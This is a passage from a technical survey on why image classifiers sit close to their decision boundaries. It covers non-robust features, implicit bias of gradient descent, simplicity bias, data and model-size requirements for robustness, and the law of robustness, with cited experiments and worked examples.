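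| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Nine ImageNet classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the better evidence, although its accuracies are lower, because with random targets a perturbation might add a little of the target's visible appearance, and the new network could learn from that. When Ilyas and colleagues made the random-target pictures with a robust network, whose perturbations should carry little non-robust information, CIFAR-10 accuracy was still 25.2%.

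When the target is always the next class, learning from visible features lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Every training picture of a dog is labelled "frog", so a network that learned to recognise dogs by their shape would call ordinary dogs frogs. This happened when the researchers used a robust network to make the perturbations. The new network gave the next class's label to 65.5% of test pictures and the correct label to only 5.8%. With perturbations from an ordinary network, it gave the correct label to 43.7% and the next class's label to only 16.2%. It had mostly learned from the faint perturbations, even though visible features consistently predicted the training labels.

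This is hard to reconcile with the idea that overfitting alone makes networks fragile, since patterns that occur only by chance in the training set wouldn't help on new pictures. Researchers interpret what the new network learns in different ways, and these interpretations bear on why perturbations transfer between networks. The basic result has held up. Crawford and colleagues obtained accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4% on CIFAR-10. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-target version on five collections of medical pictures, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Their networks did much better than chance on all five, reaching 59.24% accuracy on microscope pictures of tissue, where chance is 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where it is 50%.

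### When the patterns mislead

Whether a classifier is right to use such patterns depends on the images it will be given. Mouton and colleagues found that networks with standard training did better than adversarially trained ones on ordinary medical images. On the tissue images, for example, they scored 88.55% against 76.08%. After changes such as blurring, added noise and JPEG compression, the adversarially trained networks did better, with 45.78% against 24.89%. The order also reversed on three of the other datasets, but not on the chest X-rays.

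The patterns may sometimes mislead a classifier even on unmodified pictures. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared a standard ResNet-50 with a mildly robust one on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. On 10.0% of the pictures only the standard network was right, and on 4.28% only the robust one was. When fine detail was removed from the pictures in the second group, the standard network classified up to 31.8% of them correctly, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that the detail had misled it.

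Some recovery was inevitable because the standard network had misclassified all these pictures, so any change in its answers could only help. Two separately trained networks would also classify some pictures differently for unrelated reasons. The net effect still favours the standard network by almost six percentage points, as one would expect if faint patterns usually predict the correct label.

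Li and colleagues question whether the patterns should be called useful. They made CIFAR-10 pictures that should contain only non-robust features and trained networks on them in four ways, three of which use no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. They trained a simple classifier on each network's outputs and divided its accuracy by the accuracy with ordinary pictures. The lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.307 for non-robust features, against 0.791 for robust ones. They call the non-robust features shortcuts that work only for a particular kind of training. But the explanation of small margins requires only that the patterns help in training with labels, which is how most image classifiers learn.

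### Is the definition too broad?

Any function of the input counts as a feature under the definition, including the classifier's own score. If a classifier is accurate but an attacker can usually reverse its answer, its score will generally be useful and non-robust. Saying that fragile classifiers rely on non-robust features would then mean little more than that they are fragile. Prach and Lampert (2024) object in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that such a general definition reveals little about the data.

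The definition also covers cases that don't fit the view. In the two-point example of boundary tilting, the score a + 10b predicts the class perfectly, but a perturbation slightly longer than 0.1 can reverse the prediction. The score is therefore a useful, non-robust feature, even though b is always zero in the data and so carries no information about the class.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this looseness but reply that training on the relabelled pictures is a stricter test. If an attacker perturbed the two points and relabelled them, the attack would mostly change b. A new classifier could learn that b predicts the new labels, but this would be useless on ordinary data, where b never varies. The new networks did well on ordinary pictures, so at least some of the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur there. However, the experiment identifies those patterns only through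 a trained network.

### Predictive directions with almost no variance

Prach and Lampert avoided this dependence by choosing directions from the pictures without using labels or a trained network. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the pictures vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on through all 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10.

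A direction with little variance can predict the class well. Ilyas and colleagues analyse this for two Gaussian classes, where the best classifier weights each independent direction by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose the class means are 1 and −1 in direction A, with a standard deviation of 1, and 0.01 and −0.01 in direction B, with a standard deviation of 0.005. A alone gives 84% accuracy, B alone 98%, and the two together 99%. But the best classifier gives B 400 times the weight of A, so a typical L2 margin is only about 0.0125, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses A alone. In their analysis, adversarial training has the same effect as increasing the variance in every direction, which mainly reduces the weight of low-variance directions like B.

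Prach and Lampert kept only selected components of each picture, in both training and testing, and trained an ordinary convolutional network on the result. They also trained a network whose design limits how fast its scores can change, so a large enough gap between scores certifies that small perturbations cannot change its answer. The last column gives the share of training pictures that this second network classified correctly with a certified L2 margin of at least 36/255, or about 0.14.

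| Components kept | Share of variance | Test accuracy of ordinary network | Certified robust accuracy on training pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 93% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% |
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 2,049–3,072 | 0.02% | 39% | 0% |

The first 512 components hold 98% of the variance, yet an ordinary network still classifies 85% of test pictures correctly without them. Accuracy is 39%, almost four times chance, with only the last 1,024 components, and just 43% with only the 16 components that have the most variance. When Prach and Lampert combined those 16 with components 513 to 3,072, the ordinary network reached 86%, but certified robust accuracy on test pictures was only 35%. They liken this combination to a theoretical example in which learning a robust classifier takes far more data.

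Colour values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the last 1,024 components of a typical picture have a combined L2 length of about 0.2. This is close to the mean distance of 0.21 at which Croce and Hein found errors in their eight-layer network. An attacker who can make changes of this size could erase all of these components from a typical picture, along with any information they contain about its class.

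This answers much of the objection that the view is empty, because anyone can compute these linear directions from the pictures, and they predict the labels of new pictures despite their tiny variance. The result also distinguishes the view from Tanay and Griffin's account, in which a classifier tilts towards low-variance directions because it overfits, since some of those directions in CIFAR-10 contain real information about the class.

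But the experiment shows only that a network can learn from low-variance directions when it is given nothing else. The network may not learn from them when it is given the whole image. The first 512 components alone give 91% accuracy, so the other 2,560 add at most about three percentage points.

### How much of the margin the patterns explain

The frequency experiments of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues are better evidence about networks trained on whole pictures. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified only 27.45% of test pictures correctly after the researchers removed the high frequencies, so it relied heavily on them. But a network trained without high frequencies was only about three percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures, and its boundary was far from the pictures in the high-frequency directions. Standard training therefore placed the boundary close to the pictures in directions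 that contributed little to accuracy.

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how far an attacker must move a picture to change the patterns that networks learn from the data. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights, assuming that what all the copies respond to comes from the data rather than from chance in one training run. They then used the copies' gradients to perturb pictures until the original network changed its answer. The mean perturbation size was 0.38 in L2 and 0.013 (about 3.3/255) in L-infinity. For an adversarially trained network, the means were 1.61 and 0.051, about four times as large.

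Attacks that use the original network's gradients often succeed with smaller perturbations. At a budget of 3/255, PGD fooled the ordinary network on more than 96% of pictures. About 40% of the successful perturbations changed the copies' average output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between pictures of the two classes. At 8/255, this share was 0.2%. If Crawford and colleagues' assumption holds, patterns in the data are enough to put the boundary within a few steps of size 1/255 from a typical picture, and irregularities of the individual network often bring it closer.

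## The view that training settles on narrow margins

Another explanation of small margins is that equally accurate classifiers with wide margins exist for the same data, but ordinary training doesn't produce them. Researchers call a training method's tendency to produce one kind of solution, out of the many that fit the data, its implicit bias. The frequency experiments of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues give this explanation tentative support, because standard training put the boundary close to CIFAR-10 pictures in directions that added little to accuracy.

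This explanation seems to contradict a well-known theorem that gradient descent tends towards the widest possible margin for linear classifiers. Gradient descent is the usual training method, and it changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss.

### The linear case

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied a classifier with the score w·x on data that it can separate perfectly. Larger weights always lower the loss, so the weights grow without limit, but only their direction affects the classifier's answers. They proved that this direction approaches the one that puts the boundary as far as possible, in L2 distance, from the nearest training example.

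This happens without an explicit term in the loss, because the slope of the loss falls exponentially as the score gap grows. If one example has a gap of 10 and another a gap of 20, the first affects the weight update about e^10, or 22,000, times as strongly. Nearly all of each update therefore comes from the examples with the smallest gaps, which in a linear classifier are the ones nearest the boundary.

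Even a linear classifier can miss the widest margin if its score includes a constant, as in w·x + c. Gradient descent treats c as one more weight, so it favours solutions in which w and c are small together, although only the size of w affects the margin. Suppose the inputs are a and b, with one class at (11, 1) and the other at (9, 1). The score a − 10 gives these points 1 and −1, with a margin of 1. The score a − 5b − 5 gives them the same values, but its squared weights and constant add up to 51 instead of 101. Gradient descent therefore tends towards the second score, whose margin is 1/√26, or about 0.2.

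Nar and colleagues argued in 2019 that this makes cross-entropy loss partly responsible for adversarial examples when the data vary in few directions. They proposed computing the loss on differences between examples of opposite classes, which cancels any shared offset. In the example, the difference is (2, 0), so b gets no weight. With this loss, they reported far fewer vulnerable pictures on a two-class CIFAR-10 task. Subtracting the average picture from every input, a common step before training, would also fix the example, but it would not remove the offset in a network's hidden layers, where ReLU outputs are never negative.

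### Margins in weight space

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the linear theorem to deep networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the score by c^L for some fixed L. Many ReLU networks without added constants have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. Lyu and Li track the quantity

smallest score gap on the training set / ‖θ‖^L,

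where ‖θ‖ is the L2 norm of the list of all weights. This is a margin in weight space. Once the loss is low enough, a smoothed version of it never falls. The weights approach a direction that meets the first-order (KKT) conditions for a maximum, which every best solution meets but other solutions can meet too.

In a linear classifier without a bias term, the weight-space margin equals the smallest L2 margin on the training set. In a fully connected ReLU network, it is only a lower bound on that smallest margin. This is because ‖θ‖^L limits how fast the score can change, but the score may change much more slowly near an example, so raising the bound may not necessarily widen the input margin.

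*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example of two networks that rank in opposite orders on the two kinds of margin. The training set has d examples, each with d inputs. The i-th example has the value √d in position i and zero elsewhere, and half the examples belong to each class. Each network has one hidden unit per example, and its score is the sum of the outputs of one class's units minus the sum of the outputs of the other's.

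- In the first network, unit i computes ReLU(2x_i/√d − 1).
- In the second, unit i computes ReLU(x_i/√d).

Both networks give every example a score of 1 or −1, depending on its class. In the first, a unit stays off until its input rises above √d/2, so a perturbation shorter than √d/2 can affect only the example's own unit and can't reverse the answer. In the second, any increase in input switches on a unit other than the example's own. An attacker can raise each of the d/2 inputs that belong to the opposite class by 4/√d. Each of those units then outputs 4/d, and their combined output reverses the score by shifting it by 2. The perturbation has a length of 2√2, or about 2.8, whatever the value of d.

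If d is 10,000, no perturbation shorter than 50 fools the first network, but one of length 2.8 fools the second. The second network still has the larger weight-space margin, because its squared weights and constants add up to 10,001, compared with 20,004 for the first.

### Nearly perpendicular data

Vardi and colleagues proved that training really does lead to fragile networks of this kind under certain assumptions. The network has two layers and any number of hidden ReLU units. The m training examples all have length √d, and each class has at least a fixed share of them. If p is the largest absolute inner product between two examples, then

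m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)),

which means that the examples are nearly perpendicular and fewer than the input values. Training takes infinitesimally small steps and continues until the loss approaches zero.

A sufficiently wide network can classify such data with L2 margins proportional to √d. In the trained network, however, a perturbation of length proportional to √(d/m) is enough to change the answer for every training example. The same perturbation works for all of them, apart from its sign. It is a scaled-down copy of the sum of one class's examples minus the sum of the other's.

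This works because the first-order conditions require each hidden unit's weights to be a weighted sum of training examples. An attacker can add or subtract about 1/m of every example, and the m effects on the score add up to a constant. The examples are nearly perpendicular, so the perturbation's length grows more slowly than its effect on the score, to about √m × √d/m, or √(d/m). This resembles Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about thousands of aligned changes, except that the effects are summed over training examples instead of colour values.

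In simulations with 100 to 1,000 input values, the perturbation stayed much shorter than √d even when there were far more examples than the theorem allows. It changed the classifier's answer for every example whose score gap was close to the smallest, and these examples made up at least 92% of the training set. Changing the number of hidden units from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference.

### Clustered data

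The theorem by Vardi and colleagues covers only the examples used in training. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended it to new examples and much larger training sets. The data form k clusters, each belonging to one of two classes, whose centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to each other. The training set has at least k(ln d)² examples.

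Under these assumptions, the trained network classifies almost every new example correctly, however many hidden units it has. But a single perturbation of length proportional to √(d/k), added or subtracted depending on the class, changes almost all of its predictions. A network with one hidden unit per cluster would withstand perturbations of length up to √d/8. Near any example, that network responds only to changes in the direction of one cluster, while the trained network responds to changes in the directions of all k clusters.

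Overfitting can't be the cause of the small margins here, because the network does well on new examples. The data doesn't require small margins either. Frei and colleagues point out that a nearest-example classifier has margins proportional to √d when the clusters are tight.

Ignoring an unknown constant, the theorem gives a perturbation about 1/√k as long as the input, where k is the number of clusters. Its assumptions allow at most about d/10 clusters for inputs with d values, so for ImageNet pictures, which have 150,528 values, this ratio can't fall below about 0.8%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured a ratio of 0.19% for GoogLeNet. The constant could explain the difference, but nobody has shown that photographs form thousands of nearly perpendicular clusters.

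### Learning averages

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that, when a network trains on data of this kind from small initial weights, every hidden unit's weights point close to the average of all the cluster centres in one class after a finite number of steps. The proof needs the number of input values, d, to grow at least as fast as k^10, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that means about ten billion input values, ignoring a constant. In simulations, averaging also appeared with ten clusters and only 3,072 input values.

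If averaging makes a network fragile, training it to tell the clusters apart should help. Li and colleagues proved that it does for their data. A network trained to identify each input's cluster has margins proportional to √d when its predictions are converted back into the two classes. The finer labels don't guarantee this by themselves, since another network can identify every cluster correctly and still be fragile, but gradient descent with those labels leads to the robust solution.

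Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the two-class labels and changed the hidden units. Their "polynomial ReLU" raises the ordinary ReLU output to a power p, then divides by the length of the unit's weight vector raised to the power p − 1. For inputs of length 1, the result is the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by cos^(p−1) θ, where θ is the angle between the input and the weights. With p = 3, an input at 60 degrees produces a quarter of the ordinary output.

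This changes what the units learn early in training, when their weights are still small and change mostly in direction rather than size. In an ordinary ReLU network, all the examples that activate a unit influence its direction equally, so it turns towards their average. With p = 3, examples at a smaller angle to the unit's weight vector have more influence, so the unit tends to turn towards a single cluster.

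For K clusters with perpendicular centres of length 1, Min and Vidal compared two hand-built classifiers that are both accurate on ordinary inputs. The one that uses class averages fails at perturbations slightly longer than 1/√K, which is 0.1 for 100 clusters. The one that uses individual clusters fails at slightly more than √2/2, or about 0.71. Min and Vidal conjectured that training finds the class-average classifier with ordinary ReLU units and the individual-cluster classifier with p of at least 3, and simulations with ten clusters were consistent with this. Li and colleagues proved the ReLU half of the conjecture in a slightly different setting.

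### Slow progress towards the best margin

Min and Vidal proved in 2025 that training with their units can find robust solutions, but the proof gives no limit on how long that takes. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, show how slow such progress can be even in a tiny network. It has one input x, two hidden units and the score

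ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂).

There are two training points, one from each class, at 1 and −1. The best boundary is at 0, which gives a margin of 1. Late in training, the boundary is at

(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the initial weights, and the denominator grows as ln(t), where t is the number of steps. The boundary approaches 0, but for almost all initial weights the gap between the margin and its best value shrinks only as 1/ln(t). Halving the gap therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues had found the same rate for linear classifiers.

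Training can make the margin worse at first. If both constants start at zero, as they often do, the boundary starts at 0 and the margin is already the best possible. Unequal initial weights then push the boundary away, and it returns slowly. In about 10% of the simulated runs that learned to classify both points, the numerator approached a value of at least 1. In those runs, the margin would come within 0.01 of the best only when the denominator reached about 100, after roughly 10^43 steps.

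Smorodinsky and colleagues think it highly improbable that larger networks would converge faster. But slow convergence doesn't necessarily leave a small margin. If the gap were exactly 1/ln(t), the margin in this example would be 0.86 after a thousand steps and 0.93 after a million. So slow convergence alone wouldn't explain why photographs lie so close to the boundary.

### Simplicity bias

A network can also have a narrow margin because it ignores part of the evidence. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using inputs that contain several features, each enough to identify the class. In one dataset, every picture joins a handwritten digit to a more complex photograph.

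After training, they randomised some features to remove any information about the class. They then measured how often the network scored an example of the correct class above one of the other class. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect classification gives 1. Randomising the simplest feature reduced the result to about 0.5, while randomising all the complex ones left it at 1.00. This held for several network designs. The networks had relied entirely on the simplest feature, a tendency known as simplicity bias. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines this bias formally and establishes it for networks with one hidden layer.

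Ignoring features can greatly reduce a classifier's margin. If 100 features each have the value 1 in one class and −1 in the other, a classifier that adds them all has an L2 margin of 10, but one that uses a single feature has a margin of 1. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), Shah and colleagues regard simplicity bias as a root cause of adversarial vulnerability. This seems to conflict with Ilyas and colleagues' view that networks learn any pattern that helps. Both views can be right if the faint patterns in photographs are simple for a network to compute, even though people can't see them.

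The training method also affects which features a network uses. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent with Adam, a popular method that adjusts the step size for each weight. In one simulation, one class has its centre at (−0.375, 0) and the other has two clusters, centred at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). Gradient descent learned a vertical boundary through the origin, which uses only the first input and is 0.225 from the nearest centres. For a simplified version of Adam, the paper's theorem predicts a bent boundary that is at least 0.31 from every centre. The best possible boundary is 0.335 from the nearest centres.

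Their theorems assume unlimited training data and a simplified loss. In a test on MNIST digits with a coloured patch that also predicted the class, Adam produced larger margins overall. Even with Adam, though, Min and Vidal's MNIST networks with ordinary ReLU units were clearly less robust than those with polynomial units.

### Training for wide margins

If ordinary training settles on narrow margins, a different objective might widen them. Elsayed and colleagues put their estimate of the margin into the training loss. Ding and colleagues proposed max-margin adversarial (MMA) training in 2018. For each correctly classified example, it searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the network's answer. It then lowers the loss at the perturbed input, which pushes the boundary away from the example. Adversarial training with PGD uses the same limit on perturbation size for every example,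 while MMA training adapts the limit to each example's current margin. Ding and colleagues reported robust networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

For linear classifiers, a recent theorem shows how adversarial training changes the implicit bias. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, study an attacker with an L-infinity budget ε. The worst perturbation lowers the correct class's lead by ε times the L1 norm of the weights, so the loss for an example x with label y (1 or −1) is

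log( 1 + exp( −y w·x + ε‖w‖₁ ) ).

One theorem shows that, with any constant step size, the weights approach the robust maximum-margin direction, which has the widest L2 margin when the whole cube of allowed perturbations around each example counts as data. The theorem assumes that some linear classifier separates all the cubes. An earlier proof needed step sizes that shrink exponentially as the number of inputs grows.

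One example has two points of the same class, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), and a boundary that must pass through the origin. Standard training tends towards weights proportional to (2, 1), for which the smaller of the two points' L-infinity margins is 1.25/3, or about 0.42. Adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 0.25 tends towards weights proportional to (1, 0), which give both points a margin of 0.5.

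The distance between the current direction and the final one again shrinks slowly, as ln(ln t)/ln t, and the example shows that this rate can't be improved in general. Feng and Paudice also proved that, for any budget and any number of steps, there is a dataset on which the loss is still well above its minimum when training ends.

### Tests in deep networks

Most of these theorems concern linear classifiers or networks with one hidden layer, and the strongest ones assume that the training examples are nearly perpendicular to each other. Experiments with deeper networks support parts of the explanation.

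Li and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with either the usual ten classes or two broad ones, such as odd and even digits. They converted the ten-class networks' scores into two-class answers and attacked both kinds of network with L2 PGD. The networks trained on ten classes were more robust on both datasets, as the theory predicts. But ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already train on ten classes and still have tiny margins, so labels that detailed are far from enough to produce wide ones. Li and colleagues also found averaging in a CIFAR-10 network, but only after they replaced its last layer with two layers like those in their theorem and trained just those two.

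Min and Vidal tested their units on photographs from 256 classes, which they grouped into ten. They used a pretrained deep network to turn the photographs into features and trained only a shallow network on top. Higher powers p made the shallow network more accurate and more robust. On MNIST, polynomial units also improved robustness in telling odd digits from even ones, but the units did not learn individual digits, so the theory's explanation for the improvement doesn't directly apply.

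Lyu and Li got more hopeful results by training convolutional networks on MNIST long after the networks classified every training picture correctly. With a constant step size, the weight-space margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012. Longer training also noticeably improved L2 robustness on both training and test pictures. The conflict between the two kinds of margin that Vardi and colleagues proved for idealised data therefore doesn't appear in every real network.

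Adversarial training is the clearest evidence that the same network could have wider margins than standard training gives it. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, it made a CIFAR-10 network far more robust without changing the architecture, but the network lost some accuracy on ordinary pictures. The robust classifier in the theorems is as accurate as the fragile one, but these experiments don't show that such a classifier exists for photographs.

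## The view that wide margins need far more data and larger networks

In the theorems on implicit bias, training could reach a wide-margin classifier but settles on a fragile one. Another view is that the wide-margin classifier exists, but finding it takes far more resources than finding an accurate one. Prach and Lampert take people as proof that it exists, since we recognise photographs despite faint perturbations. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why no known method produces a robust classifier:

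1. None exists.
2. Finding one takes too much training data.
3. A modest amount of data contains enough information, but finding the classifier takes too much computation.
4. Nobody has hit on the right algorithm yet.

Other researchers add that the network may be too small.

### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a model with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. The i-th of the d input values is Gaussian with mean yθ_i and standard deviation σ, where the θ_i are typically about 1 in size and σ is a small multiple of d^(1/4). A linear classifier with weights y·x, computed from a single labelled example (x, y), has an error rate of at most 1%.

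Suppose that d is 10,000, every θ_i is 1 or −1, and σ is 5. The weights from one example are mostly noise, but the noise averages out over 10,000 values, and the classifier errs on fewer than one new input in 10,000. The noise still reduces the L-infinity margin, because it adds to the sum of the absolute weights. A typical score is 10,000 and that sum is about 40,700, so the margin is about 0.25. Averaging y·x over more examples removes the noise from the weights:

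| Training examples | Typical L-infinity margin |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.46 |
| 25 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

The number of examples needed for a given margin grows in proportion to σ², and therefore to √d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / ln d examples, up to a constant factor, robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget ε is barely above 50%, which a classifier can get by always giving the same answer. In the proof, the attacker computes the best estimate of θ from the training examples, subtracts it from new inputs of one class and adds it to those of the other. The two classes then look the same to anyone who knows only the training examples. When examples are few, every coordinate of the best estimate is close to zero, so the shift fits within the budget.

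The result depends on the kind of data. If every input value is exactly 1 or −1, a classifier can first round each value to the nearer one, which undoes any perturbation smaller than 1. One training example is then enough for robustness as well. MNIST is close to this case, and a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training digits a network needed for robustness, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

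Experiments on photographs show a similar gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. Schmidt and colleagues used PGD to train a large network that classified nearly all CIFAR-10 training pictures correctly under attack, but only 47% of test pictures. In their experiments on SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training pictures than accuracy under attack did.

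### A rule that has to be memorised

Prach and Lampert constructed a family of tasks in which the gap is exponential. Each input has d coordinates. The first d − 1 are each 1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule φ assigns a class to each combination of them. The last coordinate is a tiny number δ for one class and −δ for the other.

A linear classifier that uses only the last coordinate is always right, but its margin is δ. A classifier that rounds the other coordinates and applies φ is also always right, and it withstands any perturbation shorter than 1. Learning this second classifier, however, requires learning φ. An attacker can set the last coordinate to zero, and the remaining coordinates give the learner no information about combinations it has not seen.

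For 50,000 training examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the theorem uses 23 coordinates. The first 22 have about 4.2 million (2^22) possible combinations, so the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. On the rest, any learner is right half the time on average over all possible rules, so its overall robust accuracy is at most 50.6%. Each further coordinate doubles the number of examples needed.

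This is compatible with a theorem by Bubeck and colleagues that counts against the idea that robustness takes too much data. They proved that if every task in a family has a robust classifier, a learner with unlimited computing power can find it with a number of examples that grows only as the logarithm of the number of tasks. The Gaussian model has essentially 2^d tasks, so the theorem allows the number of examples to grow in proportion to d. With 22 coordinates there are 2^(2^22) possible rules φ, and the logarithm of that is in the millions.

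The amount of data photographs require thus depends on how many rules could plausibly connect their visible features to their classes. An arbitrary φ has no pattern, which is hardly true of the difference between cats and dogs. Bubeck and colleagues also showed that the logarithm stays manageable if a neural network of limited size could generate each class's pictures. The exponential theorem therefore describes the worst case, and only experiments can show how much data real pictures need.

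### What more data adds

Prach and Lampert trained networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes, with more passes through the smaller ones to keep the amount of computation equal. As in their principal-component experiments, they used certifiable networks called 1-Lipschitz, whose outputs can't change by more than the input does. Each doubling of the data added about five percentage points of certified robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 36/255. With the full training set, this accuracy reached 62% on test images. More computation on the same data helped much less, and the benefit shrank as computation increased.

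Limits of the networks themselves did not explain the low figure. After 3,000 passes through unaltered training pictures, a fully connected network was certifiably robust on almost all of them to perturbations of length 1, about seven times the usual budget. Its results on test pictures were much worse at every budget. Prach and Lampert also trained the same architecture with different settings of one loss function. One setting gave 93.2% accuracy and no certified robustness, while another gave 76.8% accuracy and 61.7% certified robust accuracy. The architecture could generalise well and fit pictures robustly, but no setting achieved both.

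In principle, enough data would make even a method as simple as a nearest-example classifier robust, because such a classifier has wide margins once every test picture has a close neighbour of the right class. Prach and Lampert estimate that CIFAR-10 would need at least 10^31 pictures for the nearest neighbour to be at a distance of about 1.

Synthetic pictures are a cheaper source of data. Prach and Lampert trained on up to a million CIFAR-style pictures from a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. Certified robust accuracy kept rising as the data grew past the size of the original training set. The gains eventually shrank for 1-Lipschitz networks of fixed size, while networks with randomised smoothing continued to improve. Hu and colleagues had earlier reached 78.1% certified robust accuracy with a carefully designed training method and a million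 generated pictures.

The difference between 62% and 78.1% doesn't isolate the effect of synthetic images, because the training methods also differed. Hu and colleagues also filtered their synthetic images with a model trained on 940 million images, so some of the benefit may have come from real images outside CIFAR-10.

More data doesn't necessarily widen the margins of a network with standard training. In the Gaussian model, averaging over more examples widens the margin even without attacks during training. But in Prach and Lampert's model, a classifier that relies on the last coordinate is perfectly accurate no matter how much data there is, so standard training doesn't steer the network away from it. The CLIP classifier has tiny margins despite CLIP's huge training set, which fits Prach and Lampert's model better.

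### Small networks under adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of network size on MNIST by repeatedly doubling the size of a small convolutional network. The smallest version had two filters in its first layer, four in its second and a layer of 64 hidden units. Small networks learned to classify digits accurately with standard training, but gave every picture the same class after PGD training at a budget of 0.3.

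Such a collapse makes sense if a network is too small to separate the cubes of allowed perturbations around the digits. An accurate but fragile classifier fails on almost every perturbed digit, while one that always gives the same answer is right about 10% of the time, and no attack can change its answer. As Mądry and colleagues enlarged the networks, the loss on perturbed pictures fell for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) estimate in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters (a network's weights and other adjustable numbers) and reached about 95% at three million.

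### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke offer a theoretical reason why size matters. Their law concerns the Lipschitz constant L of a network's score, which is the steepest rate at which the score can change anywhere. If the score is 1 on a training example and the boundary is at 0, the example's L2 margin is at least 1/L. Suppose that there are n training examples with d input values each, that inputs have a length of about 1, and that some of the labels are noise. Up to constants and logarithms, any network with p parameters that fits the data more closely than the noise should allow has

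L ≥ √(nd/p).

MNIST has 60,000 training pictures of 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. Leaving out the constants and logarithms, the law gives:

| Parameters | Smallest possible L | Margin guaranteed by that L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60,000 | 28 | 0.036 |
| 470,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 47 million | 1 | 1 |

About n parameters are enough to fit n labels, but fitting them smoothly takes d times as many. The proof has three steps:

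1. Take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. If the data have concentration of measure, its value is nearly the same at most inputs, so it is unlikely to match random labels of 1 and −1. The chance that it fits all n is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
2. A network with p parameters can represent only about exp(p) noticeably different functions.
3. If p is much smaller than nd/L², even the best of these functions is very unlikely to fit. So p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

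The law can't be much stronger, because a function with a smooth bump at each training point fits the data with a constant L and only n(d + 1) parameters. The law still applies to a small network made by compressing a large trained one, but stopping training before the network fits the noise can avoid it.

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with practice in what they call a highly speculative discussion. For MNIST, they replace the number of pixels with an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which gives one to ten million parameters. This roughly matches the sizes at which Mądry and colleagues' networks became robust. For ImageNet, they assume an effective dimension of a thousand or more and predict 10 to 100 billion parameters, whereas the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would lower the requirement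 to about 0.6 billion parameters.

A large Lipschitz constant doesn't imply that most margins are small, since the score may be steep in only a few places. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit all the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. Their law of robustness therefore limits the guarantees a small network can offer, but it doesn't show that a typical test image lies close to a boundary.

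### Where the law stands in 2026

Later work has changed some of the law's assumptions. The original law measures fit by squared error, and according to *Does Order Matter* (2026), Das and colleagues extended it to common classification losses. For data without concentration of measure, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) gives a weaker lower bound, which suggests that a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough but doesn't prove it.

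*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) covers data in which extreme values are more common than in a Gaussian. For such data, the original bound holds only while the number of parameters is at most roughly proportional to n. For larger networks, the proven lower bound on the parameters needed for a constant L falls from about nd to about n√d. For MNIST, that would be 1.7 million instead of 47 million.

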